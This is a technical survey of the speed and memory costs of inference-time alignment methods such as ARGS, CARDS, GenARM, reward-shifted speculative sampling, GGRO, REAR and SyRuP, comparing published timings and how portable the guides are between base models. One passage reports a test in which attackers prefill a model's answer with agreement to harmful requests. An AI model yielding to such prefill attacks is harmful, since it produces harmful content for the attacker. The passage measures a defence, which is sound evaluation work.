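When a model writes a single response, memory reads usually limit its speed more than arithmetic does, because the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory on every pass. The weights of LLaMA-7B take up 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's RTX A6000, used in several of these tests, can read at most 768 gigabytes per second, so each pass takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the GPU's top speed.

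The GPU can therefore read the weights once and use them to process many sequences in the same pass. Servers use this technique, called batching, to answer many users at once. A guided method can use it to score ten candidates or write 20 responses at once. On an idle GPU, the additional sequences add little time. On a busy server, they take places that other users' requests would have filled. If a server can handle 60 sequences per pass, it can serve 60 users at once without guidance but only three with best-of-20, a 95% drop in capacity. Each of those three users may still wait hardly longer than before.

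CARDS is hard to batch because its segments vary in length. Li and colleagues tried ending the segments of all responses in a batch together, when their average uncertainty reaches the threshold. With Mistral-7B, going from one response at a time to batches of four lowered the average reward from 12.17 to 9.74 and raised the number of base-model calls from 568 to 927. GPT-4's ratings fell less, from 7.66 to 7.48 out of 10. The results do not include timings, so it is unclear how much time batching saved.

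### Memory for the guide's weights

Xu and colleagues give the sizes of two guides built from LLaMA-7B. An ordinary reward model has 6.61 billion parameters, which take up 13.2 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. GenARM's guide is slightly larger, at 6.74 billion parameters or 13.5 gigabytes, because its output layer covers the whole vocabulary. Training it took only 4% longer, a little under three and a half hours.

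Either guide roughly doubles the memory needed for the weights of a 7-billion-parameter base model, to about 27 gigabytes. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter base model need 140 gigabytes, and the same guide increases that by only about a tenth.

The figure of a tenth assumes that both models store their weights at the same precision. Operators often quantize large models, storing each weight in fewer bits, as Xu and colleagues did with their 70-billion-parameter model. At four bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 35 gigabytes, and a 16-bit guide with seven billion parameters adds 39% to that.

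### Memory for a second KV cache

A small guide does not necessarily have a small KV cache. Many recent models save space by sharing keys and values between parts of a layer, but older or smaller models often do not. The table compares three pairs of models. Xu and colleagues used Tulu 2, a family of models based on Meta's Llama 2, to test a small guide on larger models. TinyComma is the small model in Anchored Decoding.

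| Base model | Guide | Guide's weights as a share of the base model's | Base cache per token | Guide cache per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | GenARM guide built from LLaMA-7B | 100% | 512 KB | 512 KB |
| Tulu 2 70B | GenARM guide built from Tulu 2 7B | 10% | 320 KB | 512 KB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | TinyComma 1.8B | 2.5% | 320 KB | 192 KB |

In the Tulu pair, the guide has a tenth of the base model's parameters but a larger cache. The cache hardly matters for a single short exchange. With LLaMA-7B, a prompt and response totaling 256 tokens need about 0.13 gigabytes of cache per model, or 1% of the memory the weights take up.

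Guidance adds proportionally more memory when a server handles many conversations at once. Suppose a server runs the Tulu pair for 100 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. The base model's cache takes up 66 gigabytes and the guide's 105 gigabytes. The guide's weights and cache together then add 58% to the memory the base model needs, rather than 10%.

Methods that explore several continuations need still more memory. Best-of-20 with LLaMA-7B takes about 2.7 gigabytes of cache if it generates all 20 responses at once and each keeps its own copy of a 128-token prompt. A 48-gigabyte GPU can easily hold that cache for one user, but it can't hold the caches for 20 users.

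### The published timings

Li and colleagues timed 100 responses with each method. Best-of-20 took 234.7 minutes, ARGS 238.7, TreeBoN 96.2 and CARDS 75.8. They base their claim that CARDS saves about 70% of the time on the comparison with Best-of-20 and ARGS. It saved 21% compared with TreeBoN. Xu and colleagues measured the time each method took to generate 128 tokens. The table converts both sets of results to seconds per response.

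| Method | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenARM | – | 7.28 |
| ARGS | 143.2 | 7.74 |
| CARDS | 45.5 | 87.09 |
| TreeBoN | 57.7 | – |
| Best-of-20 | 140.8 | – |
| Transfer Q | – | 130.53 |

Test results conflict on whether ARGS or CARDS is faster. ARGS took three times as long as CARDS in tests by Li and colleagues, but CARDS took 11 times as long as ARGS in tests by Xu and colleagues.

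More recent measurements do not settle the question. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, timed ARGS to show that rescaling rewards before using them for guidance adds almost no time. ARGS averaged 14.05 seconds per prompt. In a separate test in the same paper, on 50 prompts with ten candidates per token, it took 29.51 seconds, about twice as long, and the difference remains unexplained.

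### What explains the differences?

The models, response length and hardware cannot account for a factor of 18. Both Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used the LLaMA-7B base model and the reward model that Khanov and colleagues released with ARGS, and both capped responses at 128 tokens. Xu and colleagues ran their timings on an RTX A6000. Li and colleagues list the same GPU and the L40S, which has the same amount of memory and reads it only slightly faster.

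The number of candidates explains part of the difference between the two results for ARGS. Li and colleagues scored 40 candidates per token, and Xu and colleagues scored ten. Wang and colleagues found that going from ten candidates to 20 raised the time for ARGS from 29.51 to 54.70 seconds, while the average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.20. If the time kept rising at the same rate, 40 candidates would take about 105 seconds. Scoring four times as many candidates should therefore take at most about four times as long, which still leaves a factor of more than four between the two results unexplained.

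Batching and caching probably account for most of the rest. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, ARGS made 1,408 passes in 7.74 seconds, or 5.5 milliseconds per pass. With 16-bit weights, the GPU needs about 17 milliseconds just to read the weights for a separate pass, so the software must have scored the candidates in batches. It must also have cached the prefix, because rereading the response for every candidate would have taken about seven seconds even at the GPU's top arithmetic speed, and the more than two seconds for the base model would have pushed the total past 7.74.

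The slower result is consistent with software that scores the 40 candidates one after another. Li and colleagues' figures for ARGS work out at 27 milliseconds per pass, close to the 28 milliseconds for GenARM, which has nothing to batch when it writes a single response. But scoring the candidates together without a cache could take just as long, and the published timings don't show which method was used.

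The same reasoning casts doubt on the result for best-of-20, which took 55 milliseconds per base-model pass. Li and colleagues also timed a method that generates complete responses one at a time until one scores high enough, and it took 53 milliseconds per pass. The similarity suggests that best-of-20 also generated its responses one at a time, although the method does not require this. Generating them in parallel at the same speed per pass would have taken about seven seconds plus scoring time, making best-of-20 much faster than CARDS. Xu and colleagues likewise write that best-of-16 takes 16 times as much inference time on the base model. That is a fair estimate of the computation, but a user with an idle GPU would wait much less than 16 times as long.

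The time CARDS takes also depends on its settings. When Li and colleagues varied its reward target and its tolerance for low-scoring segments, the time for the same models ranged from 55 minutes to more than three hours. A stricter threshold could therefore explain why CARDS took twice as long in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but the published results do not show whether it did.

Some of the differences in running time may be noise. Two of the settings Li and colleagues tried both needed about 689 passes per response, yet one run took 58 minutes and the other 76. Their default settings took 75.8 minutes in one experiment and 66.1 in another. Differences of 20 or 30% between methods, such as the lead of CARDS over TreeBoN, are too small to trust without repeated runs.

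The papers establish that the number of candidates matters but cannot explain the whole gap. The arithmetic also shows that Xu and colleagues' version of ARGS used both batching and caching. The reason the other version was slower is still a guess.

### When a small guide costs more than its arithmetic

Anchored Decoding offers a cleaner measurement because He and colleagues also timed the base model on its own. The method aims to stop a large model from reproducing copyrighted text. It does not use a reward model, but like GenARM, it runs two models once per token and multiplies their weighted probabilities. In the main timing test, the large model was Llama 3.1 70B and the guide was TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues had trained only on openly licensed text.

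The large model performs 140 billion operations per token by the 2N estimate and the small one 3.6 billion, so guidance adds 2.6% to the arithmetic. Generation was 1.1 times slower, a drop in speed of about 10%. Two older methods that combine the same pair of models, CP-Fuse and TokenSwap, were 1.3 times slower with the same estimated arithmetic.

He and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from moving data and from making the two models wait for each other. At every token, the software collects probabilities for about 128,000 vocabulary entries from both models, then searches for the mixture that stays within a set KL divergence from the small model. These steps add little arithmetic, but the next token cannot start until they finish. He and colleagues did not time the steps separately, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

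Running time also doesn't shrink in proportion to model size. TinyComma has 2.5% of the large model's parameters but took 44% as long to produce its first token, 80 milliseconds compared with 181. The two models would have needed 261 milliseconds if run one after the other. They needed only 196 because He and colleagues ran them at the same time, each on its own H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU. The slowdown of 1.1 therefore leaves out the cost of a second GPU, which operators without spare hardware would have to buy or rent.

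Software quality can matter even more. He et al. also built a version that works on bytes instead of tokens, so the two models don't need to share a tokenizer. It first checks how strongly the prompt resembles text that the large model has memorized. In the token version, this check adds almost no overhead because it reuses the initial processing of the prompt. In the byte version, it raised the delay before the first byte from 0.19 to 3.57 seconds, although the estimated arithmetic per step is the same with and without the check.

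### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring how much time guidance adds requires timing the unguided base model on the same hardware and software. The tables from Li and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues compare guided methods only with one another, so they do not show the added time. We can estimate it roughly for GenARM, which runs two models of almost equal size once each per token. The base model should account for about half of GenARM's 7.28 seconds, so guidance roughly doubles the time.

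The measurements should also separate the delay before the first token from the speed afterwards. He and colleagues do this by timing the same prompts twice, once with a single output token and once with up to 200:

speed = (tokens in the long run − tokens in the short run) / (time of the long run − time of the short run)

Subtracting the short run's time removes the time spent on the prompt. The timings are averages of three runs after two warm-up runs, which reduces the kind of noise visible in the CARDS figures. A comparison of search methods also needs the number of candidates, the use of caching and batching, and the quality reached at those settings, because CARDS and best-of-N can both reach a higher reward by taking more time.

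The largest gaps in the data are memory use and performance under load. None of the four papers' timing tables includes peak memory, and only the Anchored Decoding table includes throughput (tokens produced per second). That test used batches of only four prompts, far fewer than a busy server would handle.

The ranking of methods could depend on how busy the GPU is. On one idle GPU, ARGS with ten candidates needed 1,408 passes per response and GenARM needed 256, but ARGS was only 6% slower because the GPU had spare capacity for most of the extra work. A server busy with other users' requests would have little spare capacity, so ARGS would probably be much slower than GenARM there.

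## How can the extra cost be reduced?

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation guidance needs by letting a small model write drafts, guiding only part of the response, or replacing the reward model with a much smaller one. Most of them compare their methods with best-of-N or another slow search, so a method several times faster than its baseline can still be slower than the unguided model. Some methods also save computation by using information that only one base model can supply, which makes the guide harder to reuse with other base models.

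### Drafting with a small model

Speculative sampling speeds up unguided generation. A small draft model writes the next few tokens one at a time, which is quick because the GPU has few weights to read. The large model then processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass and computes its own probability for each one. That pass reads the large model's weights only once, so it takes little longer than writing one token.

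The software checks the drafted tokens in order and accepts a token v with probability

min(1, large(v | prefix) / draft(v | prefix))

At the first rejection, the algorithm discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token v with probability proportional to max(0, large(v) − draft(v)). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the large model's probabilities. Each pass through the large model therefore yields at least one token.

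Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The software accepts a drafted "yes" three times out of four and a drafted "no" every time, so "yes" appears with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It replaces each rejected "yes" with "no", which raises the probability of "no" to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, and a poor draft model only slows generation.

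### Putting the preferences into the draft model

In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the draft model as the guide. They fine-tune this small model on preferred responses and then train it further with DPO, so no separate reward model has to run during generation.

The ordinary acceptance rule would defeat the purpose, because it restores the large model's own distribution and removes the preferences. It would also reject most of the draft. With OPT-6.7B as the large model, the acceptance rate for tokens from the small OPT-125M fell from 33% to 8% after preference training. Li and colleagues therefore compare the large model with the draft model as it was before DPO:

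acceptance probability = min(1, large(v) / draft_before(v))

The drafted tokens still come from the model after DPO. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement with probability proportional to

max(0, draft_after(v) · (large(v) / draft_before(v) − 1))

The intended result is large(v) · draft_after(v) / draft_before(v). The ratio draft_after(v) / draft_before(v) measures how much a token's probability in the draft model rose or fell through preference training, and it replaces exp(r/β) in the target formula.

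The paper includes a proof that the output follows the RLHF target exactly, but the proof assumes these products already add up to one. Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the draft model before DPO gives them 0.5 each, and the draft model after DPO gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The products are 0.3 and 0.6, which rescale to target probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67. The algorithm instead produces the tokens with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so in general it only approximates the target.

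The table shows the average time per response of up to 128 tokens, with the average score from a separate reward model in brackets. Best-of-N used ten responses for Llama-3-8B and five for the OPT models.

| Large model | Unguided | Ordinary speculative sampling | Reward-shifted | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 s (5.63) | 7.6 s (5.74) | 10.7 s (6.14) | 58.0 s (6.37) |
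| OPT-6.7B | 5.5 s (3.21) | 3.1 s (2.00) | 7.8 s (3.88) | 22.7 s (3.28) |
| OPT-13B | 9.5 s (3.13) | 14.9 s (3.85) | 13.6 s (4.06) | 69.4 s (3.49) |

Reward-shifted sampling was 2.9 to 5.4 times faster than best-of-N but took 40 to 65% longer than the unguided model. The best-of-N baseline was itself slow. Generating ten responses with Llama-3-8B took nearly nine times as long as generating one, so the software probably did not batch them.

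The scores for the OPT models are hard to trust. Ordinary speculative sampling leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, so its average score should match the unguided model's. Instead, its score was 1.21 points lower with OPT-6.7B and 0.72 points higher with OPT-13B. These unexplained differences are about as large as the improvements from reward-shifted sampling, and all the figures come from a single run. The result for Llama-3-8B is more believable, but best-of-ten scored higher on that model.

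The draft model must share the large model's vocabulary, because the acceptance rule compares two probabilities for the same token. In principle, one aligned draft model could work with every large model that has that vocabulary. Li and colleagues trained a different draft model for each large model, so their results don't show whether this works.

### Correcting the reward for the smaller writer

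*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) keeps the reward model and uses a small model to draft whole steps of a solution, mostly to mathematical problems. The small model writes n versions of the next step, and a process reward model, which can score unfinished solutions, gives each version a reward between 0 and 1. The large model then computes the probability it would have given each version, which takes one pass instead of one pass per token.

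Choosing by reward alone would pull the output towards the best of what the small model tends to write. Geuter and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the reward:

corrected reward = r + (1/β) · log(π_B / π_S)

Here π_B and π_S are the probabilities of the step under the large base model and the small model. In this paper β multiplies the reward, so a larger β means stronger guidance, the reverse of its meaning in the target formula. The correction comes from rewriting the target so that the small model's probability appears in front:

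π_B · exp(βr) = π_S · exp(βr + log(π_B / π_S)) = π_S · exp(β · corrected reward)

The software draws one of the n steps with probability proportional to exp(β · corrected reward). It keeps the step if the corrected reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model writes n steps of its own, and the software chooses among them using their ordinary rewards.

The experiments used β = 20. At that setting, if a step with a reward of 0.8 is 100 times less probable under the large model than under the small one, its corrected reward is 0.57 and it passes. If it is 1,000 times less probable, its corrected reward is 0.45 and it fails. The rule therefore also rejects some correct steps just because the large model would have worded them differently.

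Geuter and colleagues prove that the method without the large-model fallback approaches the target as n grows. But if rewards go up to 1, the number of candidates their bound requires grows with exp(2β). At β = 20 that is more than 10¹⁷ candidates per step, while the experiments used at most 256. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but it does not guarantee that the method gets close to the target at these settings, so the evidence that it does must come from the experiments.

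Compared with having the large model write all n candidates for every step, guided speculative inference cut the total time per problem by 17 to 22% when a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafted for a 7-billion-parameter one, and by 26 to 28% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafted for a 14-billion-parameter one. With the larger pair and 16 candidates, accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. The small model, the large model and the reward model each had their own GPU, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model took up a considerable part of the time.

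The method may suit busy servers better than ordinary speculative sampling. Geuter and colleagues cite measurements in which, at large batch sizes, a leading form of speculative decoding produced up to 50% fewer tokens per second than the large model alone. Drafting whole steps avoids this problem because both models can generate many candidates in parallel.

Each draft model in these tests came from the same Qwen family as its large model. The reward model takes plain text as input and is less restricted. The same reward model guided both pairs of draft and large models, with β and the acceptance threshold unchanged.

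### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

Another way to save time is to skip intervention wherever the base model's next token is nearly certain. CARDS uses entropy to decide where to end a segment. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) use entropy to decide where to intervene, and they change the text instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

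In GGRO, the base model writes until the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, which ends the segment. The reward model scores the text and then runs a backward pass, a calculation normally used to train networks. The resulting gradient estimates how replacing the segment's first token would change the reward. The software inserts the most promising replacement, called a nudging token, and the base model rewrites the segment from there. After up to eight rounds, the software keeps the version with the highest reward. One backward pass covers the whole vocabulary, whereas ARGS needs a forward pass for each candidate. However, the gradient only roughly estimates a token's effect.

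The table gives the total time for 100 responses and the peak memory on a 48-gigabyte GPU. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a reward model of about the same size. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are sets of multiple-choice questions on which the models reasoned at length. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests.

| Method | HH-RLHF (min) | ARC-Challenge (min) | MMLU-Pro (min) | Memory, HH-RLHF (GB) | Memory, HEx-PHI (GB) |
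| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARDS | 92.4 | 285.9 | 528.3 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 99.8 | 339.8 | 566.7 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Best-of-64 | 200.7 | 1,091.7 | 1,293.3 | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| ARGS | 211.6 | 637.7 | 1,455.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| GGRO | 252.2 | 273.7 | 366.7 | 33.1 | 32.0 |

GGRO took about a quarter as long as best-of-64 on the reasoning questions and was 31% faster than CARDS on MMLU-Pro. On the short HH-RLHF answers, it was 26% slower than best-of-64 and took 2.7 times as long as CARDS. Lin and Zhang call the overhead modest, but their comparison doesn't include unguided decoding. GGRO took two and a half minutes per HH-RLHF answer, while unguided Llama-3-8B took 6.5 seconds to write 128 tokens in the tests of reward-shifted sampling.

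The two models' weights take up most of the memory. GGRO needs 10 to 14% more memory than CARDS, partly for the backward pass. The figures for best-of-64 depend on the batch size, which Lin and Zhang set as high as the GPU allowed.

Intervening less often saves time but weakens the guidance. Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on harmful requests where the attacker had begun the model's answer with a phrase of agreement. The unguided model gave a harmful answer in 54% of cases, best-of-64 in 34% and GGRO in 26%. On the first 100 requests, raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced the share of nudging tokens from 9.7% to 6.3% but increased harmful answers from 26% to 38%. GGRO was fast on the reasoning questions, where it used the higher threshold.

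GGRO needs the reward model's weights as well as its scores, because it computes gradients. The gradient has one entry for each token in the reward model's vocabulary, so the base model has to share that vocabulary. Lin and Zhang paired Llama base models with Llama reward models and used a Qwen reward model for Qwen3-8B.

### Spending the budget at the start

The blockwise search of Quamar and colleagues tries more candidates for the early blocks of a response than for later ones. Where an ordinary search might try three candidates for each of four blocks, theirs might try six for the first block, then three, two and one. Both generate 12 blocks in total. In general, the number of candidates shrinks by a constant factor from one block to the next, while the total stays fixed.

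With a budget equal to 30 complete responses, this front-loaded schedule beat best-of-30 in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task, measured by how often GPT-4.1 preferred the guided answer to an unguided one. Averaged over eight models, that share rose from 70% with best-of-30 to 77% with the schedule on HH-RLHF, and from 55% to 64% on grade-school mathematics. An even schedule did worse, and one that saved most of its candidates for the end did worse still. Early choices therefore seem to matter enough to outweigh the poor reliability of early scores.

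This is an improvement in quality for the same amount of computation, not a measured saving in time. An operator could presumably match the quality of best-of-30 with less computation, but how much less is unclear. The method only requires the base model to be able to continue a text, so one reward model per task could serve all eight base models.

### Scoring with the base model's own probabilities

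Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, do without a reward model. Their method applies when someone has written the preference down, for example that the user dislikes games and wants other ways to study mathematics. The software computes the probability of each response twice, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it. A response that becomes much more probable when the preference is present probably fits it well. The score is

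score(y) = λ · log p(y | question, preference) + (1 − λ) · log p(y | question)

At λ = 1, this score is the ordinary log probability with the preference included. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 20 for most tests, which adds 19 times the change in log probability that the preference causes. For example, a response with a log probability of −50 with the preference and −52 without it scores −50 + 19 × 2 = −12. Another response with a log probability of −45 in both cases scores −45, so it ranks lower even though it is more probable.

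Generation already produces the first log probability, and the second takes one extra pass over the finished response. The software can then use the score in best-of-N or in a tree search that extends promising partial responses. The table shows timings for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a server with eight GPUs. The best-of-N methods sampled 16 responses.

| Method | Seconds per answer | Relative to unguided |
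| --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 0.20 | 1 |
| Best-of-16 with REAR | 2.80 | 14 |
| Best-of-16, base model asked to judge its own answers | 4.00 | 20 |
| Best-of-16 with an external reward model | 4.70 | 23.5 |
| Tree search with REAR | 9.60 | 48 |

Best-of-16 was 1.7 times faster with REAR than with the external eight-billion-parameter reward model, and it chose better answers on three of four tasks. But it still took 14 times as long as the unguided model, because the base model has to write 16 responses no matter which method scores them.

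Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without training, keeping λ at 20, and it improved results on all three benchmarks they tried. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, a written preference for factual answers reduced the rate of hallucinated image content from 28% to 22%. Each base model scores its own responses, so REAR has no separate guide to transfer between models. This also means that REAR can only strengthen preferences the base model already understands. When users had only hinted at their preferences, best-of-16 with REAR raised the score only from 12.0 to 16.2 out of 100.

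The wording of the preference matters less than its relevance to the task. On mathematics problems, a detailed instruction to work rigorously raised accuracy from 74.6% to 82.6%, and a one-line instruction to solve the problem step by step raised it to 81.8%. An instruction to write fiction left accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.8%.

### Reading the base model's internal states

An ordinary reward model reads the prompt and response from scratch, although the base model has already processed both. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, reuse that work by taking the base model's internal states at the last tokens of the question, the user's profile and the response. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each state is 3,584 numbers. A small network with 2.8 million parameters turns the three states into one score.

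The network learns to pick the response closest to what a particular user would have written. For each training prompt, the base model generates 64 candidates, and each candidate's label is its word overlap with the user's text. Matching a user's writing is a narrower goal than helpfulness or safety, so the results may not extend to those.

Scoring 64 candidates took 0.098 milliseconds with the small network and 2.38 seconds with an eight-billion-parameter reward model, about 24,000 times as long. This comparison assumes that the software saves the internal states during generation. The version that Ma and colleagues built recomputes them in a separate pass, and with that pass included, scoring with the small network was 18 times faster. Some of the gap is due to the reward models running on slower software.

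The saving is smaller still for the whole task, because the base model takes 0.65 seconds to write the 64 short candidates. Writing and scoring them takes about 0.8 seconds with the small network and 3.0 seconds with the reward model, so the user waits roughly a quarter as long. With long answers, writing the candidates takes about 11 seconds, so faster scoring saves a smaller share of the total time.

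On all nine datasets, the small network chose better than four general-purpose reward models but worse than an eight-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned for each dataset. A 30-million-parameter version of the network achieved 45% to 94% of the larger model's improvement over a single random sample.

The network can also steer a single response, so the model doesn't have to write 64. When the next token is uncertain, the software uses the network's gradient to raise the scores of tokens that should lead to a higher reward. On short texts and long answers, this worked as well as choosing among two to four complete candidates.

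*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) uses a model's internal states to guide every token, with the aim of making the model follow its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer. A small reward head compares the model's current state with its stored states for the system prompt and produces a vector, z. The reward for a token is the dot product of z with that token's vector in the base model's output layer.

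SyRuP adds a contrastive signal, the difference that the system prompt makes to the base model's own scores:

score(v) = base(v) + w₁ · reward(v) + w₂ · (base(v) − neutral(v))

Here neutral(v) is the score the base model gives token v when a neutral prompt replaces the system prompt. Computing it takes a second pass through the base model at every token. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5.

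| Method | Time relative to unguided | Peak memory (GB) | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 1.00 | 2.9 | 3.25 |
| System prompt marked with asterisks | 1.00 | 2.9 | 3.56 |
| Reward head only | 1.04 | 3.1 | 3.43 |
| Contrastive signal only | 2.02 | 3.0 | 3.68 |
| Full SyRuP | 2.18 | 3.1 | 3.95 |
| GenARM | 2.80 | 6.4 | 3.74 |
| ARGS | 5.13 | 10.2 | 3.19 |

The reward head adds only 4% to decoding time, but alone it helped less than putting asterisks around the system prompt, which adds no overhead. Most of the improvement requires the contrastive signal, which doubles decoding time. Full SyRuP was still faster than GenARM, used half the memory and was rated higher.

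Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward head for each of their three main base models, using 65,000 pairs of responses per head. A head takes one model's internal states and output vectors as input, and another model may represent the same text with different values or a different number of them.

### Are the cheapest methods the least portable?

The table lists what each method requires of the base model. The costs come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

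| Method | Measured cost or saving | What it needs from the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small ranking network | 18 times cheaper scoring than with a reward model | Internal states |
| SyRuP's reward head | 4% slower than unguided | Internal states and output vectors |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 40 to 65% slower than unguided | The draft model's vocabulary |
| SyRuP's contrastive signal | 2.0 times the unguided time | Next-token scores |
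| Guided speculative inference | 17 to 28% faster than the same search with the large model | Probabilities for the drafted text; tested within one family |
| Best-of-16 with REAR | 1.7 times faster than with a reward model, 14 times the unguided time | Probabilities for its own responses |
| GGRO | From 26% slower to 75% faster than best-of-64 | The reward model's vocabulary |
| Adaptive blockwise search | Better answers for the same computation | Text only |

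The two guides that add the least computation, the ranking network and SyRuP's reward head, are also the least portable. They reuse internal states that the base model has already computed, and those states are meaningful only within that model. An ordinary reward model has to process the text again, but it can score text from any source.

REAR is the clearest exception. It also reuses the base model's work, but it uses probabilities, which mean the same thing in every language model. Its scoring is therefore portable and takes little compute, although the search around it still takes a lot. Adaptive blockwise search is another exception, since it redistributes computation without adding any and works with any text model. GGRO is an exception in the opposite direction because it depends on a shared vocabulary and was still the slowest method in the table for short answers.

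Poor portability matters less when a guide is quick to rebuild. Ma and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training prompts for each long-answer dataset. At 11 seconds per prompt, a new base model of similar speed could write the training candidates in two to three hours on one GPU, and training a network with 2.8 million parameters adds little time. An operator who seldom changes base models might prefer rebuilding the guide to using a portable reward model that slows down every response.

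## Does guidance made for one text model work on another?

A reward model for finished text gives a response the same score whichever language model wrote it, so best-of-N can use the same reward model with any text model. A guide that steers individual tokens also has to predict how the base model will continue the response, so the ideal guide differs between base models even when the reward is the same. In experiments, guides have mostly kept working on larger models of the same family. There is less evidence about other families, but it suggests that methods that choose between blocks of text transfer better than methods that adjust single tokens.

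### The exact rule for the next token

The target formula assigns a probability to every complete response. The probability of a token v as the next one follows by addition: sum the target probabilities of all responses that begin with the prefix and v, then divide by the sum for all responses that begin with the prefix. The base model's probability for each of these responses is a product of three parts, for the text so far, for v and for the completion z that follows v. The first part and the constant Z(x) appear in every term of both sums, so they cancel, leaving

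target(v | prefix) = base(v | prefix) · F(v) / Σ base(u | prefix) · F(u)

F(v) = Σ base(z | prefix, v) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The first sum runs over all possible next tokens u and the second over all completions z, and y is the finished response. F(v) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's own completions after v. In the bleach example at β = 1, F is 1 for "Yes" and 0.75 × 2.72 + 0.25 × 7.39 = 3.89 for "No". Multiplying these values by the base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling gives "No" a probability of 0.72, as before.

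Averaging over unguided completions is correct even though guidance continues after v, because the exponential gives high-reward completions the same extra weight that later guidance will give them.

The reward in F(v) does not depend on the base model, but the weights of the completions do. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it ends well and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 0.5. A good ending then counts exp(2) = 7.39 and a bad one counts 1. Two base models are choosing between tokens A and B:

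| Base model | Good endings after A | Good endings after B | F(A) | F(B) | F(A)/F(B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 90% | 50% | 6.75 | 4.19 | 1.61 |
| Model 2 | 10% | 50% | 1.64 | 4.19 | 0.39 |

The right guide favours token A for model 1 and token B for model 2. If both models start with equal probabilities for the two tokens, exact guidance raises the probability of A to 62% in model 1 and lowers it to 28% in model 2.

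Suppose an operator uses model 1's guide on model 2, which then finishes the response alone. Model 2 ends well 30% of the time without guidance, 39% with its own guide, and 25% with the borrowed one. The borrowed guide is worse than no guidance, even though nothing is wrong with the reward. Some differences between models matter less. If a third model ended well 95% of the time after either token, the borrowed guide would favour A without any benefit, but would not lower the reward.

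The value function of Mudgal and colleagues depends on the base model in the same way, although their rule differs slightly from the exact one. They average the reward before taking the exponential, which gives ratios of 2.23 and 0.45 instead of 1.61 and 0.39. Their rule undervalues tokens with uncertain outcomes, in this case B.

Even exact guidance can succeed with one base model and fail with another. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, show this by comparing two responses under the target:

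target(y₁) / target(y₂) = base(y₁) / base(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If y₁'s reward is one point higher than y₂'s and β is 0.5, guidance multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by 7.39. This is enough to make y₁ more likely if the base model is five times as likely to write y₂, but a base model that is ten times as likely to write y₂ needs stronger guidance.

### Why GenARM only approximates the target

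Xu and colleagues stress that GenARM's guide is trained only on preference data, whereas DPO is tied from the start to the model it adjusts. The guide is therefore easy to combine with different base models, but it contains no information about what any of them will write next.

The software compensates for none of this, because it rescales the probabilities at every token. Let S₁ be the sum it divides by at the first token, S₂ the sum at the second, and so on. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole response:

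GenARM(y | x) = base(y | x) · g(y | x)^(1/β) / (S₁ · S₂ · S₃ · …)

This divisor varies between responses, because each passes through different prefixes, whereas the target's Z(x) is the same for all of them.

In the bleach example, the guide follows "No" with a full stop 27% of the time and with the explanation 73%, so S₂ is 0.75 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.73, or about 0.38. After "Yes" only one continuation is possible, so S₂ is 1. Dividing by 0.38 makes the two answers that begin with "No" 2.6 times too likely relative to "Yes.", so GenARM gives "No" a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.72.

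A small sum means that the base model and the guide favor different next tokens. The exact rule would then lower the probability of the earlier token, but rescaling removes this effect. The size of the error therefore depends on the base model. If another model wrote the explanation 75% of the time after "No", the exact probability of "No" would be 0.81, and GenARM's would still be 0.87. For the same guide, the error is smaller when the base model tends to continue the text as the guide does. This is one reason to expect better results within a model family, since its models are usually trained on similar data.

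### Larger models from the same family

Mudgal and colleagues wanted to know how often a company that kept replacing its base model would have to retrain its value function. They trained the function for PaLM 2-XXS, their smallest model from Google's PaLM 2 family, and applied it unchanged to two larger ones. It lengthened the responses of PaLM 2-S and made those of PaLM 2-XS more helpful and harmless. In both cases it did about as well as best-of-N at the same KL divergence.

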